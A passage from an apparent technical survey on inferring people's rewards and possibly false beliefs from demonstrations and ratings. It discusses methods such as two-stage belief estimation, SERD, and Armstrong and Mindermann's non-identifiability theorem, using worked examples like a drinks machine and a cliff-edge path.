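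The expert in this experiment wasn't mistaken about the grid, so a prior favouring accurate beliefs could only help. With a misinformed person, the same prior pulls the estimate away from the false belief the learner is supposed to find. As λ grows, the estimated belief approaches the true dynamics wherever there are data, and the method reduces to one that assumes the person's belief is correct. A low λ allows the estimate to contain false beliefs, including ones the person doesn't have. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

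## Learning the belief first, from tasks whose goal is known

GeReL infers the reward and the belief from the same ratings, so its results depend heavily on its priors. If the learner already knows what a person wants, it can attribute odd behaviour to the person's belief. Professional tennis comes close to this case because, as Rawat and Rust explain, it is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) calculated the best serve directions for top players and found that most of the players would win significantly more often by using them. If we assume this reward and put some limits on the form of the beliefs, we can estimate what the players think their serves lead to.

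Reddy, Dragan and Levine built a general method on this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* The method first estimates T_H from a person's actions on training tasks with known rewards. It then infers the rewards of new tasks from the person's actions on them, using the estimated T_H in place of the true dynamics.

### A game with announced points

Take the edge path and the detour again, as a game with announced points. Each step costs 1, the goal gives 10 and a fall costs 100. If the person thinks the chance of slipping is p, the edge path is worth 8 − 110p to them, and a detour of n steps is worth 10 − n. They should therefore prefer the detour as long as

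n < 2 + 110p.

Someone who accepts a detour of 38 steps but refuses one of 39 must put p between 32.7% and 33.6%. (Under a softmax policy the switch is gradual, so the learner would need many choices near that length.)

When the reward was unknown, an edge penalty of 36.7 explained the same choices equally well. The game's rewards are known, which rules out that explanation, so the learner can apply its estimate of p in a place with the same ground and unknown rewards. If the person again accepts detours of up to 38 steps there, they don't mind edges as such. If they accept detours of up to 48 steps, their edge penalty is 10.

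The points must be known as well as the goal. If the rules say only to reach the goal without falling, the penalty F for a fall is unknown, and the switch comes at 2 + p(10 + F) steps. A one-in-three risk with F = 100 then leads to the same choices as a one-in-ten risk with F = 357.

The person must also play only for the announced points. Suppose their own edge penalty of 10 also affects how they play. They accept detours of up to 48 steps, and the learner infers that they believe the risk is 42%. When they accept the same detours in the new place, that belief fully explains their behavior, so the learner finds no dislike of edges.

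### Tying the choices to the belief

Reddy and colleagues assume a softmax policy with β = 1 and use a "soft" version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T_H(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over next states s′,

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over actions a.

The soft V replaces the largest Q. If two actions have Q-values of 8 and 4, V is 8.02, and if both have Q-values of 8, V is 8.69.

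For each training task i, the learner keeps a separate function Qᵢ, because the goals differ. All the tasks share one T_H. The Bellman error measures how far a Qᵢ is from the value that T_H implies:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T_H(s′ | s, a) · [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)].

The learner looks for the Qᵢ and T_H that

minimize −Σ log πᵢ(a | s), subject to δᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action,

where the sum runs over the actions the person took and πᵢ is the softmax policy for Qᵢ. Without the constraint, the Qᵢ could fit the person's choices while T_H was anything at all.

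An exact constraint is hard to enforce, so the method charges for violations instead:

cost = −Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)².

A larger ρ penalizes violations more heavily. The conflict between the two terms is limited because the choices in a state depend only on the differences between its Q-values. The learner can therefore raise or lower all of them by the same amount to reduce the Bellman error without changing the predicted choices.

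This approach needs much less computation than GeReL because the learner adjusts the Qᵢ and T_H together instead of planning again for every sample. In a continuous environment, it can't check the Bellman error at every state and action, so it checks a random sample of them.

### Why one training task isn't enough

Suppose the only training task is to reach the top-right corner of a 7-by-7 grid, and the person presses "up" and "right". They may know what the keys do, or they may believe that any key, pressed anywhere, takes them straight to the corner. Reddy and colleagues point out that a single task allows this second, degenerate answer, in which the learned belief T_H always predicts the best possible next state. In the softmax model, that belief would make every key equally attractive, so the person would press keys at random. An equally absurd variant fits the key presses better, and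 nothing in the data contradicts it. In this variant, only the keys the person tends to press lead straight to the corner.

More tasks help because T_H, the person's belief about the dynamics, has to be the same in all of them. If the target moves to the bottom-left corner and the person presses "down" and "left", T_H can explain those presses as direct jumps to the target only if those keys lead straight to that corner. From any one square, each of the four keys can jump with certainty to only one target, so the person must have some idea of a route to reach a fifth.

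A count like Rawat and Rust's shows how much data it takes to learn the belief. A policy on this grid has 147 free numbers, three for each of the 49 squares. A table of beliefs has 9,408, so even a complete policy for each of the 49 possible targets, 7,203 numbers in all, is not enough to determine it. If a person is certain what each key does, their beliefs are easier to infer than this count suggests, because when the target is the square they expect a key to take them to, no less certain belief would make that key look as good.

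The second remedy is the action-intent prior. It assumes that the person may confuse one action with another but doesn't believe in transitions that no action can produce:

T_H(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, b) · f(b | s, a), summing over all actions b.

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that someone who chooses action a in state s intends the effect that action b really has. For a person who thinks "up" and "down" are swapped, f(down | s, up) is 1. On this grid f has only 588 free numbers, and four tasks could in principle supply that many constraints.

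The prior can represent more than mixed-up keys. On the first grid, where the hole lies directly below the ledge, the belief that walking right carries a one-in-three chance of slipping is a mixture of two parts "right" and one part "down". But the prior can't represent the belief, from Marklund and Van Roy's example, that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, because no action has that effect.

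### Results with simulated people

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with 1,000 demonstrations per training task. One simulated person mixed up the four keys in the same way everywhere, and another mixed them up differently in different squares. The estimate of T_H became more accurate with more training tasks, and the consistent mix-up was much easier to learn. The action-intent prior helped with the consistent mix-up, but its effect on the other varied.

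In another simulation, arrow keys accelerated a small mass toward a target. The person thought the keys set the mass's speed directly and that the mass had no inertia, so they kept overshooting. The learner inferred both mistaken beliefs from 49 tasks.

To test reward inference, the researchers returned to the consistent mix-up, trained an agent on each learned reward and measured how much true reward it collected. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed, but the same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used the estimated T_H. An adapted version of SERD, the joint estimator, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

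However, the two-stage method also had more information than a joint estimator, because it had seen the person pursue known goals. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle learn from demonstrations with unknown rewards too, but that this usually made the correct dynamics too difficult to learn. Therefore, much of the two-stage method's advantage probably comes from the known rewards rather than the algorithm.

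### Twelve people and a spacecraft

In the study with people, twelve participants played Lunar Lander, steering a craft with a main engine and two side thrusters toward one of nine landing sites. This gave nine tasks with known rewards. After a short practice, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, with the order varied between participants.

The learner considered 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and looked for those under which people's unassisted play would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, so the researchers then varied only speed. The best fit was a game slower than the real one. Slower motion also means weaker forces, which is consistent with people playing as if they underestimated gravity.

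The assistant used this estimate to translate the player's commands. It worked out where the player expected a command to take the craft, then carried out the action whose real effect came closest:

chosen action = the a that minimizes KL(T_H(· | s, player's command) ‖ T(· | s, a)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The assistant didn't need to know the landing site. With it, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated the game differently.

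| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

Even with assistance, people on average reported that they had crashed. Without assistance, they crashed constantly but still leaned toward saying that they understood the physics. A designer who asked such people whether they understood the environment would be misled.

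Reddy and colleagues treat the improvement as a reason to trust the estimated T_H, which they could not check directly. I think it is weaker evidence than that, because the assisted craft flew 30% slower on average, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the pilot believes. They did not compare their assistant with one that simply slowed the craft down.

Players may also act as if the game were slower without believing that it is. Unassisted players took 18 actions a minute, and someone who can't react in time would play the same way. The paper itself suggests that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort. The assistant works equally well in either case, but interpreting the same person's ratings requires knowing whether they believe the game is slower.

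The study also did not test the second stage, inferring an unknown reward, with these twelve people. The evidence that a belief estimated this way improves reward learning therefore comes from simulation.

### Letting the real dynamics constrain the belief

The original SERD had a different purpose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman and colleagues set out to estimate three things from demonstrations, namely the reward, the demonstrator's belief about the dynamics and the real dynamics. The likelihood has one term for the choices and one for what happened next:

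log-likelihood = Σ [log π(a | s) + log T(s′ | s, a)], summing over the demonstrated steps.

The policy π depends on the reward and T_H but not on T. So if T_H and T are separate, the observed transitions give no information about the belief, and the learner has to infer both the reward and the belief from the choices alone. Herman and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by assuming that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics.

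When T_H and T are tied together, the human's choices are evidence about the true dynamics. Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a walk across a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. If a knowledgeable walker goes around the forest, the learner can infer that it is hard to cross, even without seeing anyone try. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics from observed transitions alone, and its estimates also transferred better to a second image. But if the walker wrongly believes that the forest is impassable, the same inference misleads the learner. Herman and colleagues left the problem of separating the human's beliefs from the true dynamics to future work.

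Wei and colleagues turn the strength of this tie into the adjustable λ described earlier. They maximize the average of

log π(a | s) + λ log T_H(s′ | s, a).

At λ = 1, this is the tied version of SERD. Wei and colleagues describe their lowest setting, 0.001, as roughly SERD without a prior. That setting produced impossible diagonal moves on their grid. These are a milder form of the degenerate answer, because the algorithm makes a demonstrated action more likely by changing T_H so that the action leads to better states.

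A high λ also helps when the expert understands the environment. Where the data don't constrain the model, the algorithm learns pessimistic dynamics, which discourages the agent from relying on guesses about unfamiliar states. On simulated walking and running robots, with ten expert trajectories, Wei and colleagues' algorithms beat earlier methods in six of nine settings. These experts, like the one on the grid, had no false belief for the algorithms to recover.

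### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists have the same problem with animals, which can't describe their goals or beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an animal acts as well as it can according to its own, possibly flawed, model of the world. The method jointly infers the animal's subjective reward and the dynamics it assumes, and allows for the animal seeing only part of what happens.

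The test task is catching fireflies in virtual reality. A firefly flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent steers toward the remembered spot and gets a reward for stopping close enough. The agent can judge its speed from the movement of the ground but never sees its own position. An error may therefore come from a wrong idea of how the controls work, from noisy perception, or from a different view of what counts as close enough.

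The method first trains a neural network that takes these internal parameters as input to act well for any setting of them. It then guesses the agent's parameters and samples what the agent might have perceived, given that guess. It adjusts the guess to make the recorded actions and the sampled perceptions more likely, then repeats the sampling and adjustment. With 500 short trajectories from a simulated agent, the estimates closely matched the true parameters.

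Joint inference succeeds here without a known reward, probably because the parameters belong to a physical model with a fixed form. The agent may be wrong about the parameters' values, but it can't believe that every action leads to the firefly. The simulated agent also came from the family of models that the method searches, while a real animal or person may not fit any model in that family. Wei and colleagues add that the method can't be used in many settings because its initial training requires a known range of tasks.

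### Going straight from behaviour to reward

If the learner has enough tasks with known rewards, it may not need to estimate the belief. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The network condenses a few trajectories into a description of the task, then predicts the reward of any state. On an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, the network came close to the best possible score. With unlimited data, its predictions are as accurate as that kind of behaviour allows.

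Even the best possible prediction can still be poor. Suppose half the people in the training data who take the long detour have an edge penalty of 36.7, and the other half have no penalty but expect to slip. A network trained to minimize squared error then predicts a penalty of about 18 for everyone who takes the detour, which is wrong for both groups. Training on known rewards lets the network learn how likely each explanation is, but it doesn't make the detour better evidence of which one applies to a given person.

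Without T_H, if someone puts a railing along the edge, Schwarzer and colleagues' network would also need new examples with railings, because their method requires the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. A learner that knows the person feared a fall can work out that the fear no longer applies.

### If the person only gives ratings

All these methods rely on people or simulated agents carrying out a task themselves, but the two-stage method could be adapted to raters. The learner would tell raters how points are scored and ask them to judge plans. In the cost function, a term for the rater's judgements would replace the term for the person's actions. With a regret model of comparisons, for example, the probability of preferring plan 1 to plan 2 would be σ(regret₂ − regret₁), with both regrets computed from Q and V. The Bellman error would not change, because it describes how the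 rater's values follow from T_H, however the rater expresses them.

The learner would have to show raters plans that nobody has carried out, or clips that stop early. If raters watch complete walks and add up the announced points, their ratings are accurate but contain no information about T_H. These same kinds of plans and clips cause the distortion in ordinary reward learning.

The learner would also get much less information from each comparison than from a demonstration. A demonstration of 100 steps with four possible actions at each step contains up to 200 bits, and a comparison contains at most one. With so little data, the learner could hardly fill in a whole table of beliefs, but it could probably estimate one or two numbers, such as the chance of slipping, from comparisons between the edge path and detours of well-chosen lengths.

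Errors in the rating model would also distort the estimate of T_H. If people approve of caution more readily in someone else's plan than in their own, the learner will overestimate how risky they believe the environment is. This error may largely cancel out if the learner uses the estimate only to interpret similar ratings, but it won't if the learner estimates T_H from people's own actions and then uses it to interpret their ratings.

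### When a belief carries over from acting to judging

A belief inferred from one task may not carry over to another, since the pendulum students' drawings hardly predicted their catching. Playing Lunar Lander is more like catching, and rating a recorded flight is more like drawing. If players in Reddy and colleagues' study seemed to believe the game was slower than it is only because they reacted slowly, that apparent belief should not affect how they rate a recorded flight.

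Whether a false belief affects both a person's control and their ratings also depends on what the belief is about. Someone who mixes up the keys steers badly, but this mistake doesn't affect their ratings when they watch only the craft's movements. A belief that ice is slippery could affect both their driving and their ratings. The action-intent prior obscures this difference because it represents every error as a confusion between actions.

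Acting in the environment can also change a person's beliefs about it. Reddy and colleagues assume that T_H stays constant, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the system unintuitive. A player sees the result of every mistake and may correct the belief within an afternoon, while a rater who only looks at plans may keep it indefinitely. People may also believe different things about a robot's driving than about their own, for example if they think the robot grips the road better.

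The transfer is more plausible between tasks that both involve planning without time pressure. Shaheen and colleagues, for example, found no detectable difference between their three games with Elfie. A T_H estimated from routes that people draw is therefore more likely to predict their ratings well than one estimated from how they handle a joystick. A designer could easily check this by announcing the points for a few new plans, asking people to rate the plans, and testing whether the estimated T_H predicts the ratings better than the true dynamics do.

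## What feedback cannot determine about goals and beliefs

A drinks machine has two unlabelled buttons, a and b, one for tea and one for coffee. A robot offers to press a button for someone who has never used the machine, and they tell it to press a. They may want tea and believe that a makes tea, or want coffee and believe that a makes coffee. Until the drink appears, both kinds of person give the same ratings, make the same comparisons and stop the robot at the same moments, so the robot cannot tell from this feedback which drink the person wants. If a really makes tea, the robot should press a for someone who wants tea and b for someone who wants coffee.

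Neither of them has to be certain. Let p_a and p_b be the chances of tea that the person thinks each button gives, and let d be how much more they value tea than coffee. To them, the difference in value between pressing a and pressing b is

(p_a − p_b) · d.

Feedback given before the drink appears can reveal this product but not its two factors. With β = 1, someone who chooses a 73% of the time has a product of 1. They may slightly prefer tea, with a d of 1, and be sure what the buttons do, or they may love tea, with a d of 10, and think that a is only ten percentage points more likely to make it. Reversing the sign of both factors leaves the product unchanged, so the same choices could also come from someone who prefers coffee and holds the opposite belief about the buttons.

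The same swap works for any number of outcomes. An action's expected value is the sum of each outcome's believed probability times its reward. If each probability and its reward move together to a new outcome, only the order of the terms changes, so the sum stays the same. Ten outcomes allow more than 3.6 million such rearrangements, and any judgement based on expected values is the same under all of them.

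In longer tasks, a flexible reward function makes the ambiguity even worse. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial reward that perfectly explains any softmax policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

Suppose someone presses *a* 73% of the time and *b* otherwise, and we assign a reward of −0.31 to pressing *a* and −1.31 to pressing *b*. Under the soft Bellman equation, every state then has a value of zero, so it doesn't matter where the person thinks an action leads. This reward therefore fits their behaviour whatever T_H is.

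Limiting the reward to a few features excludes that answer but can leave others. On the edge path, suppose the learner knows the rewards for steps, falls and the goal, and has to find only the believed chance of slipping, p, and the reward for standing on the edge tile, e. The rater values the path at −28.7, so

8 − 110p + e = −28.7, which gives e = 110p − 36.7.

The two familiar explanations are that the rater believes the chance of slipping is one in three, or that the rater gives edges a penalty of 36.7. This equation also allows a third, in which the rater believes the chance is one in two and likes edges enough to give them a reward of 18.3.

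### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes the person's false beliefs and any biases or short-sightedness. The learner is given the exact environment and the person's exact policy, which is the best data it could have.

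The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the person's policy. The learner therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the data.

An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

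- The person wants nothing, and their planner always produces this policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever action they take and 0 for any other, and always picks the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for whatever action they take and 0 for any other, and always picks the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits the policy has to reproduce it, so the explanation's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The programs for the absurd explanations consist of that shortest program plus a few extra lines.

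Simplicity isn't enough to distinguish a reward R from its opposite, −R. Someone who always maximises R behaves exactly like someone who always minimises −R. In general, negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the true explanation could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their arguments is that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on it, because even if the true explanation were the simplest, its reverse would be about as simple.

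People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless, but a learner needs some assumptions of this kind and can't get them from behaviour alone.

### What a fixed way of planning rules out

Gong and Zhang say this theorem doesn't apply to GeReL because GeReL's way of planning is fixed. The learner can't choose an arbitrary reward and then construct a process that connects it to the ratings.

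The drinks machine example shows how much this helps. Suppose the person cares about only one drink and is certain what the buttons do. In fact, button a makes tea.

| Person wants | Person thinks a makes | Button they think is best | Button that is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | a | a |
| Tea | Coffee | b | a |
| Coffee | Tea | b | b |
| Coffee | Coffee | a | b |

Suppose the person chooses button a. If the learner assumes nothing about how the person plans, all four combinations of goal and belief are possible, because someone who wants tea and thinks a makes coffee may simply choose badly. If the learner assumes that people choose what they think is best, two of the four remain: the person wants tea and correctly believes a makes it, or wants coffee and wrongly believes a makes it. The robot should press a different button in each case, so the choice still doesn't determine what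 the robot should do.

An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix also remains ambiguous when the planner is fixed. Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game instead of folding. She has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. If she wants money, she called because her cards make her think she will win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she called because his confidence makes her think she will lose. The two explanations give Alice exactly opposite rewards and different beliefs about Bob's hand, but she plans perfectly in both.

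Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we might learn which explanation is right by examining how Alice reaches her decision. If she estimates her chances from the cards, she probably wants the money. But this requires knowing what the variables in her reasoning stand for, which is hard in a computer program and much harder in a brain.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could infer how a person plans instead of assuming it. They represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out opposite rewards, so they needed a further assumption and tried two. One was that the rewards for some tasks were known, and the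 learner trained on those tasks first. The other was that the person was close to optimal. In that case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The simulated people walked on 14-by-14 grids, where a move sometimes took them sideways. Each learner saw 8,000 of their policies, and the learner with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. Some people had false beliefs about the dynamics. The overconfident ones overestimated the chance of each move's most likely result, and the underconfident ones underestimated it. Noisy versions of both followed a softmax policy. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on each inferred reward and measured the percentage of the maximum true reward it collected.

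| Simulated person | Learner assumes optimal planning | Learner assumes softmax planning | Learner sees known rewards first | Learner starts from optimal planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

The learner that started from optimal planning did well in every row, while each fixed assumption did badly in at least one. But that learner never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by more than 2.2 points, and the learner with known rewards never beat the better one, so learning the planner mostly protected against picking the wrong fixed assumption.

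The neural network was also a worse planner than an exact calculation. For the two simulated people without noise, a learner that planned exactly and did not try to learn their beliefs reached 97.5% and 98.9%. The simulated people's false beliefs were also fairly mild, and none of them had their commands mixed up. Someone who misjudges the chance of moving sideways still usually heads for the best square, and an agent that knows where that square is can collect most of the reward.

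Shah and colleagues also ran the joint learner without starting it from optimal planning. An agent trained on the rewards it learned collected only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. For the overconfident person without noise, it predicted 73% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal planning. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a learner has separated the reward from the planner correctly.

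If a person's only error is a false belief, assuming that they are close to optimal has the same drawback as Wei and colleagues' prior in favour of accurate beliefs. In the drinks machine example, the assumption favours the conclusion that the person wants tea, which is wrong if they want coffee.

### Known goals and labelled buttons

One more fact about the person can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a guest has asked for tea, and the person tells the robot to press b. The person evidently thinks that b makes tea, so if they choose a for themselves, they want coffee. The two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues works the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the impossibility theorem is about learning the planner and the reward together from one stream of data, which a learner with known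 rewards doesn't have to do. But the learner has to be right about what the person is trying to achieve in the first stage.

Knowing some of the person's beliefs also works. Suppose the machine has two more buttons, clearly labelled "tea" and "coffee". With β = 1, someone who picks the tea label over the coffee label 98% of the time has a d of 4. If they pick the tea label over a 73% of the time, then

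(1 − p_a) · 4 = 1,

so they think a has a 75% chance of making tea. If they pick the tea label over b 88% of the time, the difference in value is 2 and p_b is 50%. Even the tea label alone would show which drink they want. Button a can't be more likely to make tea than a button that certainly does, so anyone who tends to prefer the labelled button must prefer tea.

Economists have reached similar results for larger problems. Rawat and Rust explain why the analyst needs outside information. Suppose the analyst knows the person's beliefs, their discount factor and the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. On a grid with 49 squares and four actions, this leaves 147 unknown rewards, as many as the free numbers in the person's policy. Estimating these rewards uses all the information in the policy, leaving none for estimating beliefs. If the assumed reward for an anchor action is wrong,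 the other estimates will be wrong, even though the model still fits perfectly.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a 2021 survey, covers cases where the analyst doesn't assume correct beliefs. In one result, about competing firms that may misjudge each other, the data determine both a firm's beliefs and its payoffs if two conditions hold. The first is that some variable affects what the firm expects its competitors to do but doesn't directly affect its own payoff (an exclusion restriction). The second is that the analyst has good estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of that variable. These two known beliefs play the same role as the two labelled buttons. An application of this result found that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming they were correct made the effects of competition look much smaller than they were.

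The survey also describes a result by An, Hu and Xiao (2021) for a single person who faces a deadline and whose rewards and beliefs stay the same over time. Suppose someone who is about to move out can have a robot either sweep or wax the floor each day. Waxing is noisy but may keep the floor clean until the next day. On the last day, the person prefers sweeping by 2 units of reward. This is how much they mind the noise, because there is no next day to consider. The day before, they prefer waxing by 1, so they must expect waxing to be worth 3 the next day. If starting the last day with a clean floor rather than a dirty one is worth 5 to them, they think waxing raises the chance of a clean floor by 60 percentage points.

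This wouldn't work for the drinks machine, where even the last choice depends on what the person thinks the buttons do. It also fails if the person's beliefs change as they learn. When there is no deadline, An, Hu and Xiao need the stronger assumption that the person has correct beliefs about one of the state variables. For a robot, this could be the battery level, if its owner knows how fast the battery drains but misjudges how well the wheels grip. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) also lists work that recovers both preferences and possibly incorrect beliefs, again using exclusion restrictions.

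### Watching the same person in several environments

Even when the person's beliefs are correct, their behaviour in one environment is often not enough to determine the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates a harmless part of this ambiguity from a harmful one. The harmless part is that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change behaviour in any environment. The harmful part is that some rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. For example, someone in a maze who passes through y on the shortest route to x may or may not also like y. Moving the walls so that the shortest route avoids y can show whether they do.

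Amin and Singh give a procedure for a learner that can change the dynamics freely. The learner first groups the states into pairs. In each state of a pair, one action keeps the person there and another moves them to the other state, so their choice shows which state they prefer. The preferred states are then paired again, so each environment halves the number of candidates. With 49 states, finding the best state takes six environments, and finding the worst takes another six. In every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. It adjusts the odds to find the point where the person would switch. After seven more environments, it has estimated every reward to within 1% of the range, up to the harmless changes.

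A learner usually has much less control than this. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when two given environments are enough for people who follow a softmax policy. In a single environment, the learner can assign any value to each state and still find a reward that fits. With 49 states and four actions, two environments leave 98 free numbers. But the reward has to be the same in both, which gives one equation for each state and action, or 196 in total. These equations determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ in the right way, which a computer can check from the rank of a matrix. On a 10-by-10 grid, changing the chance of a random move from 20% to 40% was enough.

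Some rewards can't be identified from a person's choices, however many environments we observe them in. If no action affects the weather, a person's love of sunshine never shows in their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when the state includes a variable like the weather, which changes independently of everything else. This is often harmless, because the agent can't change the weather either. In their simulations of a windy grid, demonstrations under four wind patterns didn't determine the reward, but they were enough to train an optimal agent for new wind patterns.

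A false belief can make this kind of ambiguity harmful. Suppose a robot's mopping makes a room damp, but the person judging its plans thinks nothing the robot does affects the damp. They expect the room to be equally damp under every plan, so their feedback doesn't show how much they mind it. The robot needs that information to decide whether to mop.

### Repeating the same mistake in every environment

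Both of these methods assume that the person understands each new environment. Amin and Singh's procedure requires the person to behave optimally in every environment the learner creates. Rolland and colleagues allow for some error in the analyst's estimate of the dynamics, but not in the person's understanding of them. They show that if the analyst's estimates are close enough to the truth, a check on the estimated dynamics also guarantees that the real environments are different enough. We can't use this result to work out how far the inferred reward would be from the true one if the person had misjudged those environments.

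If the learner knew what the person believed about each environment, it could replace T with T_H in the equations. The person's beliefs would then have to differ enough from one environment to the next. If the person doesn't notice that the second floor is more slippery than the first, watching them walk on the second adds no information about their reward function.

If the learner doesn't know the person's beliefs, more environments may not help. Each new environment reveals another policy, but it can also add a new table of unknown beliefs that is far larger than the policy. To make progress, the learner has to assume that beliefs about different environments are related.

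Even if a person's beliefs always change consistently with the environment, their feedback may not reveal their goal. Suppose an engineer swaps the wires of the drinks machine and tells the person about it. The tea drinker who thought *a* made tea now asks for *b*, and so does the coffee drinker who thought *a* made coffee. They will keep giving the same answers as each other however often the engineer swaps the wires.

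The same kind of mistake makes Amin and Singh's procedure fail. Someone who always confuses the two actions will choose the one that moves them away from a state when they want to stay in it. Their least favourite state then comes out of the tournament as the best and their favourite as the worst. In the gambles, they choose the gamble when they mean to stay, so the estimates of the remaining rewards are reversed too. If the true rewards run from 0 to 1, a state worth 0.8 gets an estimate of 0.2. Further environments would only make this reversed estimate more precise.

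A change of environment is more useful if it affects the person's belief and leaves their reward alone. Suppose someone puts a railing along the edge path, and the rater now values the path at 8, the full value of a safe crossing. Let p₁ be the chance of a fall they expected before and p₂ the chance they expect now. Their judgements give

110p₁ − e = 36.7 and 110p₂ − e = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the rater believes the railing lowered the risk by 33 percentage points, but not how much risk the rater thinks is left. The rater may trust the railing completely and not care about edges, or may still expect a fall one time in ten and enjoy edges enough to give them a reward of 11. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how likely the rater thinks a fall is in at least one of the two situations. This is a much weaker requirement than correct beliefs everywhere,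 and a designer can often meet it by choosing a situation that nobody could misunderstand.

### Asking people what they expect

The most direct way to learn what a person believes is to ask. At the drinks machine, one question about what button a makes would be enough. In the Coffee Robot study, Gong and Zhang asked people how likely the robot was to spill the coffee, but they used the answers only to check GeReL's estimates. A learner could also use such answers as data.

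Reported probabilities can be more informative about people's beliefs than choices. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample came from. In some, people reported probabilities, and in others they only picked a cage. Beliefs were harder to identify from choices alone, although enough choices could still reveal them.

Offering bets is a compromise between asking raters what they believe and watching what they do. If a rater will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the robot slips, they presumably think the chance of a slip is about 30%. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) shows that rich data on choices can reveal even incorrect beliefs, as long as the value of a prize doesn't depend on which event occurs. The ticket might break this condition if the rater owns the robot, because they may need the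 dollar more if the robot has fallen and broken.

The learner needs the rater to report their believed risk fairly accurately. In the edge example without a railing, the inferred reward for the edge tile is 110p − 36.7, where p is the reported risk, so an error of one percentage point changes the reward by 1.1. Suppose the rater believes the risk is 33%. If they report 25%, the learner infers an edge penalty of 9.2, and the agent still takes the needless detour on firm ground. If they report 40%, the learner infers that they enjoy edges, with a reward of 7.3 per tile, and the agent goes out of its way to walk along them. A five-point rating scale is too coarse for this calculation.

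People may also report a belief that differs from the one behind their feedback, as the pendulum students and the Lunar Lander players suggest. A learner would be safer treating a reported belief as uncertain evidence about T_H. If the report could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, the inferred reward for the edge tile could be off by 11, and it would be unclear whether this rater likes or dislikes edges.

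## Comparing trajectory segments so that goals separate from beliefs

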